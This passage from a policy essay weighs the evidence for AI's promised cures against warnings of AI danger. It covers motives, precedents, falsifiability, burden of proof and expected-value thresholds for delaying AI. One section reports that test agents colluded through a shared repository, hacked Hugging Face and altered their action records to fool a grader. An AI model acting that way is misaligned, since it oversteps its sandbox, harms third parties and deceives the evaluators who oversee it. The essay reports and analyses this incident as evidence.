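Amodei made the best-known claims of both kinds, and his company had a lot to gain. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, while preparing to sell shares and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would burden new companies more than established ones. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the training delay became news, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.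 It adds that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay.

These motives are at least as much a reason to doubt the promise as to doubt the warning. Promising cures attracts investors and customers directly. Warning of danger is profitable only if it leads to rules that restrict Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic itself, and the company told investors in October that its safety measures might slow it down relative to competitors.

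The other participants have interests too. Bellamy's institute competes with the companies he criticises, and drug company executives have an interest in saying that discovering medicines requires a drug company. The American Conservative notes that METR, the independent evaluator that investigated the July break-in, has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

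Jacob Coxon is harder to accuse of self-interest. He resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the leading laboratories were gambling with people's lives, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Giving up money is good evidence that he believes his warning, but not that the warning is right.

### Comparable cases

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. Medical history has many such cases of real harm from delay. Forecasters can also use past rates of success and failure in drug development to predict the next decade of medicine. But no treatment has ever stopped human ageing, so they have no similar record for judging the promise of a thousand-year life.

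Claims about danger also differ in whether they have a precedent. Criminals have already built large botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, so there is some evidence for the forecast that AI agents could build a bigger one. The forecast that AI could kill everyone has no such precedent, since no technology has ever done that.

However, the lack of precedent is stronger evidence against thousand-year lives than against extinction. People have tried to defeat ageing for centuries and failed, which is some evidence that it is hard. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so there is no record of whether humanity would survive one. And if an earlier technology had ended humanity, nobody would be left to record it.

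### What anyone has tested

The July break-in is the most striking evidence of danger so far. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, an internal benchmark of skill at exploiting software flaws. According to the American Conservative, the agents began communicating through a software repository that their test environments shared, then worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also altered records of their actions to fool the automated grader. METR's August report counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. METR found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the grader worked, whereas the American Conservative says the agents believed they would find answers on Hugging Face.

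The incident shows that AI agents can cooperate in an attack nobody asked for. But nobody was hurt, and Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast assumes that capability will keep growing at its recent speed and that safeguards won't keep up. The enzyme that Claude found in September supports hopes of faster cures in a similar way. In each case, one result proved that something was possible, and people extrapolated from it to a much larger effect that nobody has observed.

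A controlled experiment gave less alarming evidence on whether AI could help untrained people make a biological weapon, as biologists and governments have feared. Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks like those involved in building a virus, either with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with almost 7 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

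This result should lower estimates of how much AI helped novices at that time, but not by much. Only nine people finished the sequence, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial did not test trained biologists or AI agents that act without instructions.

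The participants used models from mid-2025, so people who still fear this danger can reply that newer models are better. Optimists about productivity made the same reply to METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down, and METR's second experiment gave them some support. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the reply is still untested for laboratory work.

### When the claims could prove wrong

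In 2024, Amodei's five to ten years began whenever powerful AI arrived. In September 2026 he wrote of the *next* five to ten years, so the period now ends by September 2036, which makes the claim easier to hold him to.

| Claim | What would count against it | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cure most major diseases (Amodei) | Most of them still have no cure | September 2036 |
| A swarm of AI agents could take over the internet (Amodei) | Tests in which the best agents come nowhere near being able to | September 2027 |
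| The chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10% (Hubinger) | Humanity survives the decade, though this is weak evidence | September 2036 |
| AI helps novices do dangerous laboratory work | Large trials with current models find no effect | Whenever someone runs them |
| A slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable (the plaintiffs) | Products improve as fast as before | While the case is in court |

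Two of these claims are hard to test because they use the word "could." If most diseases still lack a cure in 2036, Amodei can say that AI made the cures possible but regulators or hospitals got in the way. If no swarm takes over the internet, he can say that his warning led companies to prevent it. Only the second outcome would be a success for him, but an outsider would find either explanation hard to disprove.

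Hubinger's claim is hard to refute for a different reason. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the risk is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. If humanity survives the decade, the probability that the higher figure was right falls only from 50 to 47 per cent, because survival was the likely outcome either way. Survival would be stronger evidence against a much larger estimate. The Week also reports that the OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams put the risk at 70 per cent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. If he meant the next decade, survival without either would cut the probability that he was right from 50 to 23 per cent, again compared with a risk of 0.1 per cent. But if governments do regulate, his estimate can't be tested.

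The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could act on. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) answers that such people have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chip company Nvidia, and that it paid off. He admits that Cowen may not find this satisfying. But the advice makes sense, because someone who expects very powerful AI should expect high demand for chips whether it leads to cures or catastrophe. Share prices can therefore test whether investors expect AI to become powerful, but they are a poor test of whether it will be safe, since nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. A high price for Anthropic's shares is also no evidence that AI will cure disease, because the company could earn a great deal by selling software to businesses.

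### Who has to prove their case

Who has to provide the evidence depends on the field. A drug company has to convince a regulator before it sells a drug. In the consumer lawsuit, the subscribers have to prove that an illegal agreement exists. American AI companies can mostly train and release a model unless someone else shows that it is too dangerous. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended that arrangement in September by saying that industries can regulate themselves.

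In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes shifting the burden to the developers of the most advanced models, which he compares to aircraft. Outside testers would check each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block any model that failed.

He wants the burden to get lighter for medicines designed with AI. Drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory system, partly because regulators assume most won't work. He expects AI to make that assumption outdated and urges regulators to avoid "excessive skepticism".

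These two positions are compatible, because a bad drug harms the people who take it and a regulator can withdraw it, while a dangerous AI system might permanently harm everyone. But drug trials are the best available test of Amodei's promise about disease. If regulators relaxed them because they expected AI-designed drugs to work, they would be assuming what the trials are supposed to find out. Amodei partly avoids this problem by proposing that computer simulations replace experiments only once the simulations work. Regulators can check that by running both for a while and comparing the results.

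Observer's comparison with drug approval also applies to AI's benefits, though its author doesn't extend it that far. Regulators ask drug companies for evidence that their products are effective as well as safe. None of the proposals in this dispute would require an AI company to show that a new model will bring any of the benefits its leaders promise. Omitting that requirement is sensible for an ordinary product, since customers can judge it for themselves, but makes less sense when a company asks the public to accept a risk of catastrophe in exchange for those benefits.

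### Four arguments about the standard of proof

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore figures like Hubinger's. A forecaster can get a probability from the frequency of similar past events, from a well-tested theory or from personal judgement. No past events are similar to extinction by AI, and no theory predicts it. Personal judgement works for forecasters who can learn from frequent feedback, but nobody gets such feedback on predictions of extinction.

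Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a 10 per cent estimate made this way deserves little trust. But a government's decision still implies a probability, even if nobody states one. A government that rejects a year's delay because faster AI could save lives is acting as if the delay would reduce risk by less than about 0.8 percentage points, and that figure is no more reliable than Hubinger's. The argument against trusting such estimates also applies to any probability that AI will cure ageing. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. Outside evaluators and incident reporting fit that description well. A 60-to-90-day wait fits it less well, because it is worthwhile only if it reduces risk by at least 0.2 percentage points.

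In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell raise the opposite worry, that demanding strong evidence before regulating can stop governments from acting on real dangers. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used such demands to delay regulation for years. AI companies also control much of the relevant evidence, because they decide who may examine their models and what to publish. The three researchers therefore recommend starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to report incidents and to let outsiders examine models.

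Anthropic's training delay shows why that matters. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check when the training begins. Amodei has promised to give evaluators the same access as employees, and with it they could check both.

A critic could reply that if weak evidence is enough to justify a rule, no evidence could ever show that the rule was unnecessary. Early rules can also miss their target. Amodei asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023, according to The American Conservative. But by his later account, Anthropic came to see a high risk that laws written so early would miss the real dangers and create pointless work, and in 2025 it supported laws that required disclosure. Demands for evidence can delay medicines as well as regulations, which is Amodei's complaint about drug approval. The recommendation to begin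 with rules that produce evidence still holds despite these objections, because such rules would do little harm if the danger turned out to be imaginary, but a long pause would need more support.

Another argument is that claims about catastrophe should require less evidence, because missing a real warning could lead to extinction, which is irreversible, while a false alarm only loses some time. One reply is that death is also irreversible for people who die waiting for a cure. This is true, but the formula already counts those deaths as a harm of delay. Another reply is Bostrom's concern that a ban might become permanent, which would make the loss from a false alarm irreversible too. This is a good argument against open-ended bans, but a much weaker one against a 60-day wait that ends unless an agency extends it.

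Optimists can argue that their claims should face a lower standard of evidence, because after so many technological successes people shouldn't have to prove each new benefit in advance. Amodei, who survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years earlier, describes AI as potentially the latest in "a long line of technological miracles".

The record of past technologies justifies starting from the expectation that a powerful new one will eventually do a lot of good. It gives much less support to a specific promise with a date. People remember the breakthroughs better than the therapies that failed, and even the successes often arrived late or missed the people who needed them most. None of those technologies could have killed everyone, so the record is little help in deciding whether to accept that risk in exchange for AI's benefits.

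### The same evidence and different costs of error

Both arguments for a lower bar fail to separate how to judge the evidence from how sure someone should be before acting on it. Courts judge whether a witness is believable the same way in criminal and civil trials, but they must be surer to convict someone of a crime, because sending an innocent person to prison is worse than making the wrong person pay a debt.

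On the figures used earlier, if a government waits a year before launching AI and the launch would have been safe anyway, people lose 8 life-years each on average. If it launches now and a year's wait would have prevented a catastrophe, they lose 1,040. The second loss is 130 times as large, so waiting is better whenever the chance that it prevents a catastrophe is above 1 in 130, or about 0.8 per cent. If only a tenth of the promised benefits will materialise, the losses fall to 0.8 and 140 life-years. That lowers the chance needed to justify waiting to 1 in 175, but it doesn't change how likely the danger is.

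Even a low probability of extinction can therefore justify action without any special treatment of the evidence. Someone who also raises the probability because extinction would be so terrible counts the harm twice. Suppose the evidence supports only a 0.1 per cent chance that waiting a year would prevent a catastrophe. Waiting then gains about 1 life-year per person and loses 8, so launching is better. If a cautious official rounds the chance up to 1 per cent, the gain becomes 10.4 life-years and waiting seems better, though the evidence hasn't changed. An enthusiast who treats a cure as certain because it would save so many lives makes the same mistake in the other direction.

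The ratio of 130 applies only to extinction and a one-year delay. Job losses, disinformation and most cyberattacks do limited damage, and people can repair some of it, so a government needs to be surer of those dangers before it delays something useful. A longer delay also needs a higher probability to justify it. For a ten-year pause with the full benefits at stake, the loss rises to about 80 life-years, and the pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction by almost 8 percentage points.
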